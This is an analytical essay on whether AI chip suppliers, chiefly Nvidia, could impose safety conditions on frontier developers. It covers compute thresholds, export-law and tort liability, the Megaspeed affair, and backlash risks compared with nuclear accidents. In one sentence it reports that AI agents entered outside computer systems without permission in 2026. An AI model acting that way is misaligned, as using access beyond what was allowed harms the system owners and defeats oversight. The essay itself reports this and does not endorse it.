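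The supplier could also estimate the size of a training run. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed:

100,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Some laws already use the total number of operations in a model's training to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. A supplier could therefore use chip data to detect that a developer was training a model large enough to need a safety test, but not to determine whether the model would pass.

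| Evidence | Who has it | Could chip data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which company is training the model | The developer, usually its cloud company | No |
| How much computing power the training uses | The developer and its cloud company | Roughly, if every site reports |
| Whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack | Whoever tests the model | No |
| Whether the developer released the version that evaluators tested | The developer | No |
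| Whether the developer protects the model from theft | The developer and its auditors | No |
| What has gone wrong in training or use | The developer, and sometimes those affected | Rarely |

Developers hold most of this evidence, so Nvidia would have to ask them for it. They would have good reasons not to give it to Nvidia directly, because test results can reveal how a model works, and Nvidia makes its own models and owns shares in several competing developers. An independent evaluator could examine the model and tell Nvidia only whether the developer had met the standard. Nvidia's own service similarly reports to a data centre whether a chip has passed, so the owner doesn't have to interpret the measurements.

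Even with better tracking, someone would still have to decide what counts as meeting a safety condition. This is a stronger objection to such conditions than the length of the supply chain is.

### Large developers and hidden buyers

Nvidia can identify the largest developers without tracing every chip. Even an outside group, Epoch AI, could estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used computing power equal to about six million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 2,300 times the November export rule's threshold. These companies announce many of their contracts, and Anthropic's filing for its share sale describes where its computing power comes from. Nvidia also negotiated its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio leases building by building, so it almost certainly knows what that site is for.

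These developers are also the most expensive to refuse. If no other buyer took the chips, refusing the earlier order for 100,000 of them would cost the supplier $3 billion in gross profit, while refusing 758 chips at the same price and margin would cost about $23 million. Nvidia therefore has the best view of how its chips are used by the developers whose orders are worth the most to it. A supplier that says it can't impose safety conditions because it doesn't know its end users is largely right about a small tenant at a Malaysian neocloud, but largely wrong about OpenAI.

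A small hidden buyer could still be dangerous, but a safety condition aimed at frontier developers would not be designed for it. With 758 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, a developer would need about 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It could adapt someone else's model much more quickly, for instance by removing the safeguards from one that anyone can download. Neither Nvidia nor the neocloud would be likely to notice this from the chips' power use or temperature.

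Hidden buyers can be large. The intermediary in the Supermicro case allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers, which could have contained up to about 60,000 chips at $40,000 each. If one developer had received them all, it could have trained a model above California's threshold within 90 days. But selling restricted chips to such a buyer without a licence is already illegal, and a buyer willing to use fake servers is unlikely to answer a safety questionnaire honestly. Better export enforcement would be more effective against such a buyer than a safety condition.

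Refusing to supply a developer could also make its chip use harder to see. If Nvidia cut off a developer, the developer might rent chips through subsidiaries or from neoclouds that don't vet their customers. Hiding 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult because they would need about 140 megawatts, including cooling. If the chips were split evenly between sites at ten neoclouds, each site would need only about 14 megawatts. That is still above the 10 megawatts at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to look more closely at a data centre, but many ordinary data centres are as large.

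To make the refusal work, Nvidia would need each neocloud to identify its large tenants and report when one passed an agreed amount of computing power. Neoclouds already have to collect much of this information when they operate abroad. In the United States, they would have a commercial reason to resist, because a tenant whose name went to Nvidia might move to a cloud that used AMD's chips or Google's TPUs.

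## Legal liability and reputation

The more a chip supplier finds out about its customers, the harder it will be to claim later that it didn't know what they were doing. This matters because BIS can penalise a supplier for breaking export law, victims of a customer's AI can sue it for damages, and its shareholders can sue if it misled them about its customers.

### Penalties for breaking export law

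Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale or about $375,000 per violation, whichever is higher. For most violations, BIS doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would hurt Nvidia far more than a fine.

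The table shows three of the largest recent penalties in the chip and computer hardware business, and one very small one.

| Company | Year | What it supplied | Value of the goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | Hard disk drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC | About $126 million | About $252 million |
| Cadence | 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | About $45 million | Over $140 million |
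| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | Wafers to a company linked to SMIC | $17 million | $0.5 million |

GlobalFoundries reported its own violation, and BIS reduces penalties for doing so. A company that checks its own sales and reports violations can therefore pay much less than one that waits for investigators. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, claims that export penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) points out that the statement gives no amounts.

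These penalties give suppliers a reason to check where their chips go and who owns the buyer, but not how carefully an American developer tests its models, because selling to a careless developer is legal.

### Harm caused by a customer's AI

Suppose criminals use a model that a developer trained on Nvidia chips to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. To win a negligence case against Nvidia, their families would have to prove that Nvidia owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the deaths, and that they suffered a loss. Duty and causation would be the hardest to prove, because the developer decided how to train the model and the criminals decided to attack the hospital, both after Nvidia had sold the chips.

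American courts also apply the component-parts doctrine. The maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part itself was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in building it into the product and so made the product defective. Courts reason that the seller of a general-purpose part can't be an expert on everything its customers make.

In the 1980s, the implant maker Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke down in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. Courts generally ruled for DuPont, although it had known what Vitek was making. DuPont still spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself, over a few cents' worth of Teflon per implant. Several suppliers then refused to sell materials to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers. Fear of lawsuits can evidently make suppliers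 refuse buyers, but they may refuse careful buyers as well as careless ones. The implant makers were also small customers, whereas frontier developers account for much of the demand for Nvidia's chips.

The closest AI case involves Google, which designs AI chips but had much stronger ties to the product than a chip seller normally has. A mother in Florida sued Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google engineers, after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her main claims against Google. She alleged that Google helped build its models into the chatbot, which would make Google a component maker with a substantial role. She also accused Google of aiding Character.AI, citing the computing services Google supplied and warnings from Google's own researchers. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was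 liable.

Another doctrine, negligent entrustment, fits a safety condition better. It can make a supplier liable for injuries if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the object dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind against Kmart, which had sold a rifle to a drunk man who then shot a woman. A victim might argue that Nvidia kept selling chips to a developer it knew to be reckless. But the danger would be harder to recognize than with a drunk man buying a rifle, because experts disagree about which AI developers are reckless.

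Victims have begun to sue chip companies over harm that others cause with their products. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas over chips in Russian missiles and drones. They allege that the companies ignored signs that intermediaries were supplying Russia. Earlier that year the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Mexico could not sue American gunmakers for aiding traffickers merely because they kept supplying dealers while knowing that some of the guns would reach criminals. That ruling gives the chip companies some support, but it concerned a federal statute, and state courts apply their own negligence law.

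New legislation hasn't changed chip suppliers' legal position much. California's and New York's frontier AI laws put their duties on developers. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but the maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective. Training a dangerous model on a GPU that works as Nvidia designed it doesn't make the GPU defective.

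### Why a supplier might prefer not to know

Liability for negligent entrustment depends on what the supplier knew about the buyer. If an audit reveals that a customer is dangerous and the supplier keeps selling to it, the audit becomes evidence against the supplier.

Suppose one of a supplier's ten customers is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that this customer's AI will cause $10 billion of harm. If it does, the chance that courts hold the supplier liable for the whole amount is 2% if the supplier didn't know of the danger and 50% if it did. The supplier's expected liability is then $10 million if it didn't know and $250 million if it did. Auditing all ten customers costs $10 million, and refusing the dangerous one costs $80 million, as in the earlier example of reselling an order during a shortage. All the other numbers are invented.

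| What the supplier does | Expected cost if ignorance is a defence | Expected cost if courts treat not looking as knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sells without looking | $10 million | $250 million |
| Looks, finds the danger and sells anyway | $260 million | $260 million |
| Looks, finds the danger and refuses | $90 million | $90 million |

If ignorance is a defence, the supplier does best by not looking. If it isn't, auditing and refusing is cheapest.

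Export law nearly fits the last column. BIS can infer knowledge from a company's wilful avoidance of facts, and it tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. The November 2026 presumption about foreign data centres that don't answer is even stricter.

Courts use a narrower test for wilful blindness in criminal and patent cases. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A supplier that never suspected a developer would not be wilfully blind under this test, even if it had never asked a question. Negligent entrustment has a similar gap. In American tort law, "reason to know" means having facts from which a sensible person would infer the danger, and it doesn't include a duty to look for those facts. Under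 both rules, a supplier can be liable for ignoring a warning about a developer, but not merely for failing to audit it.

Ignorance is a weaker defence for a supplier that sells to the largest developers, because they publish some of their own problems. Nvidia could hardly claim not to know about the safety concerns that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026. But pausing training also shows some care, so the pause would not prove that the developer was reckless.

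A supplier that screens its buyers may take on a legal duty as well as gain knowledge. Under American law, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, if that increases the danger or people rely on it. In a 1964 case, *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope*, an insurer that had inspected a building site for safety was liable to workers hurt when a hoist fell. Many states later passed laws to protect insurers that carry out such inspections, because they might otherwise have stopped. Similar protection for chip suppliers that screen honestly would remove much of their reason not to screen.

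In January 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told US officials that a requirement to know the customers of its cloud buyers would be a deal-killer for its H200 exports (Semafor, as relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). This is only weak evidence that Nvidia feared liability, because it may have objected mainly to the cost and the lost sales.

### The Megaspeed affair

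Megaspeed is a neocloud based in Singapore. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023, and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

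The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls. According to the joint statement with the Department of Justice, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

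BIS didn't put Megaspeed on its Entity List until November 2026. Nvidia says it had by then refused to sell to this large customer for 17 months, though no government had told it to stop. This is the best-documented case of a chip supplier turning away a buyer on its own judgement, but the refusal came a month after the government asked for the sales records. Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, testified that he had known of government investigations since "sometime in 2024". According to Engadget, he said Teter made the decision and he learned of it later.

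The refusal may also have failed. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding of large imports after that date. Malaysian trade records show imports of at least 17,544 GB300 processors in November 2025 alone. Both accounts could be true if another company supplied the chips. RedState reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. If the chips came through a server maker, Nvidia would have earned its usual profit on them, so the refusal would have cost it very little and barely restrained Megaspeed.

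*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the lawyer, Teter, contacted the Commerce Department about the case in the late summer of 2025, and that the department's investigation then stalled. Nvidia says it wanted to provide information and help stop smuggling, and Commerce says its agents followed procedure. Bloomberg reports that the sales figure Nvidia gave the government was about 50,000 chips too low.

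Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of his affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. CBS News reports that he testified the affair lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026. It therefore overlapped with the investigation and with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to her company, which was a conflict of interest whether or not she was a spy. The board voted to reinstate him later that month at a meeting that President Trump called in to, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

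At about the same time, according to the dpa-AFX report *NVIDIA-Aktie im Blick*, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and five other companies, citing a considerable risk that they would pass technology to unauthorised users. One of the others was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Reuters then found $13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware in Megaspeed's internal records, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* adds that the documents don't identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware went to China.

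| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | Confirmed by Nvidia and the US government |
| Megaspeed received Nvidia chips after that | Reported from trade records; Nvidia says it made no sales or shipments |
| Megaspeed might divert chips | The Commerce Department's stated reason for blacklisting it |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips to China | Under criminal investigation; no charges announced; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
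| Nvidia left about 50,000 chips out of its disclosures | Reported by Bloomberg; no official finding |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Reported suspicion; China denies it |

On 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. The committee meets at least quarterly and hires outside experts, and the company's trade compliance team reports directly to it. On 30 November Nvidia gave details of new posts for compliance and global intelligence. The compliance chief was originally going to report to another board committee but will now report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the full board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

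John Busenbark, a management professor, called Nvidia's compliance post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" in The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Adrian Balfour, who chairs an advisory firm, thought it normal for the compliance chief to report to the chief executive and said the important question was who could hire and fire the officer. The same test would suit an officer in charge of safety conditions, who would sometimes have to stop a sale the chief executive wanted.

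On 1 December, after a closed session, Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness". At the Senate hearing two days later, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and promised to cooperate with any inquiry. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas but doesn't view the company as a target, according to an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), an NPR story.

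Mast's phrase is a political criticism, not a legal finding, and the evidence is mixed. Nvidia did inspect Megaspeed's sites and count chips there. But the "no sell" listing suggests somebody at Nvidia was worried, and five months later Huang said publicly that the company had found "no diversion". The listing was a sensible precaution, but it became grounds for arguing that Nvidia knew more than it admitted. A supplier that dropped a developer over safety would create the same kind of evidence about all its earlier sales to that developer.

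### Statements to investors about customers

Investors can sue under the Securities Exchange Act if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to its share price, and they lost money when the truth came out. They don't have to prove that the company had a duty to screen its customers. Nvidia has faced such a claim from investors who alleged that in 2017 and 2018 it concealed how many of its gaming chips went to cryptocurrency miners, whose demand then collapsed. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to decide Nvidia's appeal, which let the case continue.

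Mark Kistenmacher, a shareholder, filed a proposed class action over Megaspeed on 9 November 2026. Anews' *Nvidia faces shareholder lawsuit over CEOs ties to suspected Chinese operative* (2026) reports that he accuses Nvidia of misleading investors when it said a review had found no evidence of diversion and when Huang called the company's dealings with Megaspeed "normal". No judge has certified a class (Levine, *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*, 2026). Another shareholder, Steve Schnipper, sued Nvidia's officers and directors on the company's behalf on 18 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Any damages in this derivative suit would go to the company. Both shareholders' claims are unproven.

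Shareholder suits also give a supplier a reason to say little about safety. If Nvidia announced that it sold only to responsible developers, and its own auditors had doubts about one of them, investors could sue after an accident. They would have a weaker case if Nvidia had said nothing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements. A supplier can reduce the risk by describing only what it does, such as requiring an outside test before shipping, without promising that its customers are safe.

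### What being thought slow cost Nvidia

Nvidia lost nearly $500 billion of market value in the week of Huang's resignation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit on all its reported sales to Megaspeed would have been about $3.5 billion. If worries about Megaspeed caused only 2% of the fall, they cost shareholders about $10 billion, almost three times that profit.

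Nobody can say what the true percentage is. Investors were also reacting to the loss of the chief executive, and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO’s exit deepens sector sell-off* mentions worries about AI funding and tighter regulation after the midterm elections. AMD and Broadcom both gained more than 4% on the day Huang resigned, so investors apparently thought rivals might benefit from Nvidia's troubles.

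Even if BIS proved that every reported sale to Megaspeed was illegal, which no official has publicly alleged, the maximum civil penalty would be about $9.6 billion, or only two weeks of Nvidia's latest net income. A stricter law could cost Nvidia more. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes that the November export rule followed mounting scrutiny of Megaspeed. Officials had other reasons for the rule, but a supplier that seems slow to police its customers strengthens the case for the government to do so.

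Nvidia was reportedly slow to act on a suspicion that the US government had already raised. The case is good evidence that a supplier should act quickly once officials are worried about a buyer, but much weaker evidence that it should look for unsafe buyers on its own initiative.

### Whether a developer's accident would hurt a supplier's name

Nvidia's customers are mostly businesses, which choose chips for their performance, price and delivery dates. They didn't visibly abandon Nvidia over Megaspeed, since Nvidia raised its growth forecast five days after Huang resigned. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, most of the public would blame OpenAI, and Meta would have little reason to stop buying Nvidia's GPUs.

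A supplier's reputation also matters to people who don't buy chips. In the late 1960s students protested against recruiters from Dow Chemical because it made napalm for the US military, although the military decided where to drop it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Nvidia competes with many other companies for engineers and needs officials to approve its exports, so a damaged reputation could hurt it even if it kept every customer. But Nvidia can distance itself from one bad customer more easily than Dow could, because GPUs have thousands of harmless uses and napalm has one obvious purpose. The Google protest is also an imperfect comparison, because the employees were objecting to their own company's work rather than a customer's.

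A supplier would find it harder to distance itself from an accident if it had financial ties to the developer or had been warned about that developer. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and guarantees OpenAI's rent in Ohio, so if either company caused an accident, critics could say that Nvidia had financed it. A supplier that kept selling to a developer after a specific warning would be asked who knew what and when, as senators asked about Megaspeed. Without such a warning, the same accident would probably do the supplier far less damage.

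### Nvidia's $250 million for British safety research

Nvidia has pledged computing time for AI safety research, which makes it look responsible at a lower cost than setting conditions on its sales. Academics at Oxford, University College London and elsewhere will use the time to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents, according to The Business Times.

The pledge comes to $50 million a year over five years. Nvidia takes in that much revenue in less than an hour at the rate of the October 2026 quarter. The pledge may cost Nvidia less than that if it values the computing time at market prices, although during a shortage it could have sold the same chips to someone else.

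One well-timed refusal might cost Nvidia no more than the pledged gift. Reselling the refused order in the earlier example costs $80 million, about a third of the gift's value. Nvidia saves more by avoiding the further consequences of a refusal. The gift doesn't drive any developer to AMD or make other buyers doubt that their orders will arrive. Nvidia also learns nothing from it about how a particular customer behaves, so it creates no new legal duty towards that customer's victims.

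The research could still do more for safety than a weak audit clause, since better ways of controlling agents could help every developer. But the money doesn't depend on whether developers use the results. To connect the two, Nvidia could require customers to pass a test designed by the British researchers. It would then have to decide what to do with a customer that failed.

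## Public backlash after an AI disaster as a long-run business risk

An AI accident could cost chip suppliers money even if nobody blamed them for it. If governments responded by stopping new data centres, every supplier would lose orders, including one whose own customers had been careful. A supplier that expects this has a selfish reason to attach safety conditions to its sales. The argument has four premises:

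1. A serious AI accident is possible.
2. The public response would reduce demand for chips.
3. Safety conditions would make the accident less likely.
4. The expected saving is larger than the cost of the conditions.

An accident is hard to rule out. In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CBS News that the industry had lied "for too long" about the technology's risks. Huang considers the current level of concern unwarranted, but the argument holds even if the chance of disaster is small, as long as the loss would be large enough. The other three premises are more doubtful.

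### A break-even example

A supplier's expected gain each year from its conditions is

G = V × d × r

- V is the supplier's market value.
- d is the share of that value it would lose in a disaster.
- r is the amount by which its conditions lower the yearly chance of a disaster.

As an illustration, take a supplier worth $5 trillion that would lose 30% of its value. If its conditions lower the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, it gains

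$5 trillion × 0.3 × 0.001 = $1.5 billion a year.

The conditions are profitable if they cost less than that. The 30% and the 0.1 points are invented, but Nvidia was worth a little over $5 trillion in September 2026. It was worth close to $6 trillion in early October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), and about $3.6 trillion on 3 December, based on its closing price. AMD was worth $768 billion on 1 December, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Shares Up 8.4%*, and about $812 billion two days later, based on the closing price in The Business Times' *As Nvidia slips, US and Singapore chip stocks make a comeback*.

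| Supplier | Market value | Loss in a disaster (30%) | Yearly gain if the chance falls by 0.1 points | Fall in the chance that would cover an $80 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | 0.005 points |
| Nvidia, 3 December | $3.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 billion | 0.007 points |
| AMD, 3 December | $812 billion | $244 billion | $244 million | 0.033 points |

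The $80 million in the last column is the cost of refusing the earlier order for 100,000 chips when another buyer is waiting. A gain of $1.5 billion would cover 18 such refusals a year. If no other buyer wanted the chips, each refusal would cost $3 billion, and the gain would cover only half of one.

The gain also looks small beside Nvidia's whole business, at about 0.3% of the gross profit that Nvidia's forecasts imply for the year to January 2028. Conditions that cut its total sales by more than 0.3% would therefore cost more than they saved. To produce the two-supplier game's assumed benefit, 4% of profit, a supplier's conditions would have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by about 1.5 percentage points.

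### Why the largest supplier has most reason to act

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, and half of that risk comes from developers that use Nvidia's chips. Developers responsible for 60% of that half accept Nvidia's conditions, while the others find different chips. The conditions prevent a third of the accidents that the first group would have caused. Nvidia then lowers the yearly chance by

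1% × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.1 percentage points.

If only a tenth of the risk comes from developers that use AMD's chips, the same conditions imposed by AMD would lower the chance by 0.02 points. That would be worth about $49 million a year to AMD, less than the $80 million cost of a single refusal. But if Nvidia acts, AMD gains $244 million a year without imposing anything, and it can also sell to the developers that Nvidia refused. So AMD does better to wait. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965: when a group shares an interest, the member with the most at stake often pays to advance it, and the smaller members benefit for free.

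AMD's stake isn't small relative to its sales, though. The company expected about $17 billion of revenue in the last quarter of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 11* (2026). At that rate, investors value AMD at about 12 times its yearly sales, compared with about seven times for Nvidia. AMD has less reason to act mainly because it supplies fewer of the developers that might cause a disaster.

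Nvidia has a similar problem because it can't influence half of the risk. An accident with a Google model trained on TPUs, or a Chinese model trained on Huawei's chips, might lead to the same public reaction. Nvidia could bear the cost of strict conditions for years and still lose 30% of its value because of an accident at a developer it had never supplied.

### American reactor orders and Three Mile Island

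Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry ruined by an accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The table shows totals of yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Years | Reactors ordered in the United States | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
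| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

American utilities ordered no reactors between the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the end of 2003. But orders had already fallen by 90% in the four years before the accident, when cancellations outnumbered new orders by almost three to one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, by the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 of the reactors they had ordered.

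Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, attribute most of the US nuclear industry's decline to economics. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 reduced this to around 3%. Utilities had ordered plants for growth that did not happen. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made plants that take many years to build extremely expensive. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants, and that the public trusted the industry less, but they consider these effects smaller than the economic ones combined. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, report that 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and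 2010 came before the accident.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American fleet. But the number of working reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had ordered earlier. The paper's argument is more plausible if it concerns new orders. Without the accident, utilities might have started ordering again once they had used up their spare capacity, and the order figures can't rule this out. In the short run, however, the accident can't have lost reactor makers more than the two to four orders a year they were still getting.

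Three Mile Island is therefore poor evidence about what an accident would do to a booming industry. Chip suppliers still have more orders than they can fill, so a moderate fall in demand would first shorten their backlog. But a collapse in orders would hurt them faster than it hurt the reactor makers, because a reactor takes years to build and Nvidia delivers most systems within months of an order. Nvidia has also promised its own suppliers $390 billion. By comparison, the American nuclear projects that utilities had scrapped by 1983 had already cost about $10 billion, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*.

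### Fukushima and the end of Siemens's nuclear business

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 is a clearer case of an accident closing a market. Germany's 17 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. The government shut eight of them almost at once and decided to close the rest by 2022. Siemens, which had built all 17, announced in September 2011 that it would leave the nuclear business. Its chief executive, Peter Löscher, told *Der Spiegel* that the chapter "is closed for us", according to Knowledge at Wharton.

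General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi built the reactors at Fukushima, not Siemens. A supplier with a good safety record at home can therefore lose that market because of an accident abroad with its competitors' products.

Siemens had less to lose in 2011 than this suggests. Power Magazine reports that Siemens merged its reactor division into a joint company with the French firm Framatome in 2001 and kept only 34%. Modern Power Systems adds that Siemens withdrew from that partnership in 2009. It was then planning a venture with Russia's Rosatom, which it dropped after Fukushima. The German government could also return to an earlier policy, since a previous government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before the disaster.

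After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Switzerland and Italy cancelled their plans for new reactors, and Japan turned away from building more. China stopped approving new plants but started again in 2012. Public opposition before an accident seems to affect how much business suppliers lose after it. Nvidia's largest customers are American, so it should pay most attention to what American voters already dislike about AI.

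### American opposition to data centres

The main new chip rule of late 2026, which covers remote access by Chinese companies, was not a response to the incidents with AI agents. According to CBS News, the Trump administration generally dismissed fears about AI safety in September.

Voters had begun to object to the data centres that house AI chips. Campaigns for the 3 November midterm elections increasingly dealt with electricity prices, environmental damage and grid reliability, according to Asianet Newsable's *This Semiconductor ETF Is Set For Its Worst Week*. Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also won the governorships of Ohio, Georgia and Texas, where companies plan large data centres, Mint's *US stock market crash* reports. The next governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged an immediate moratorium on building them, according to NDTV Profit's *Micron, AMD, SanDisk, Nvidia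 Crack Up To 10% At Open*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have promoted a national freeze on new AI data centres, the Israeli newspaper Globes reports.

UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies expect to add in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Nvidia would lose a smaller share of its orders, because it also sells chips for sites abroad and for replacing old chips in existing buildings.

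None of this opposition began with an AI accident, so it doesn't show how the public would respond to one. But candidates have already won elections while promising to stop data centres, so after a disaster angry voters would have an obvious demand and politicians would have a ready way to restrict AI. Safety conditions on developers would do nothing about today's complaints over water and electricity bills, so suppliers worried about those complaints have more reason to support cleaner power and quieter cooling than to audit developers' models.

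### The chip sell-off of 5 November 2026

Two days after the elections, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell by as much as 11.2%. Nvidia's shares fell by up to 9% during the day and AMD's by up to 17%, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lost about 2% to 2.5%. As in September, chip sellers did much worse than the largest buyers.

In Financial Express' *Chip stocks get hammered*, Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp said investors seemed to recognise that some new officials wanted to slow the building of AI infrastructure. She thought the officials were unlikely to stop it altogether. Her explanation supports the premise that political limits on construction would reduce chip sales, or at least that investors believe they would.

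But the sell-off had several other causes. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm had disappointed investors with their forecasts, and the memory maker Micron had paused plans for a factory in Taiwan during a labour dispute. Higher interest rates had made it harder for neoclouds to borrow. Kollmann points out in *AMD CEO Lisa Su Calls This Market Moment ‘Short-Sighted’ on AI Spending* that investors had also worried for weeks about the returns on AI spending.

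By 11 November, AMD's shares had risen to about 13% above their price just before the sell-off, helped by good results from the neocloud CoreWeave. The new Congress had not become friendlier to data centres in the previous six days, so investors had probably overreacted or had been worrying mainly about something else.

Nvidia's shares fell again when Huang resigned, and on 1 December they were still about 34% below their October record. *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026), which reports that figure, attributes November's losses in AI shares to circular financing, Nvidia's leadership crisis and the Democrats' gains. The 30% loss in the break-even example is not extreme for Nvidia, since its shares lost more than that in two months without any AI disaster. However, the example assumes a lasting loss, and a shareholder who waits out a temporary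 one loses nothing. A disaster that cut Nvidia's shares by 30% might cut AMD's by more, since AMD's fell almost twice as far on 5 November. If AMD's fell by 55%, the gain of $244 million in the table would become about $447 million.

### What governments might do after an accident

The effect on suppliers would depend on the form of the public response.

| Response | Likely effect on chip sales |
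|---|---|
| Lawsuits against one developer, or a boycott of it | Small, because its users move to rivals that then need more chips |
| Compulsory tests before a model's release | Small if the delays are short |
| A freeze on new data centres | Large, though owners of existing sites would still replace old chips |
| A ban on training very large models | Large while most computing power goes to research and training |
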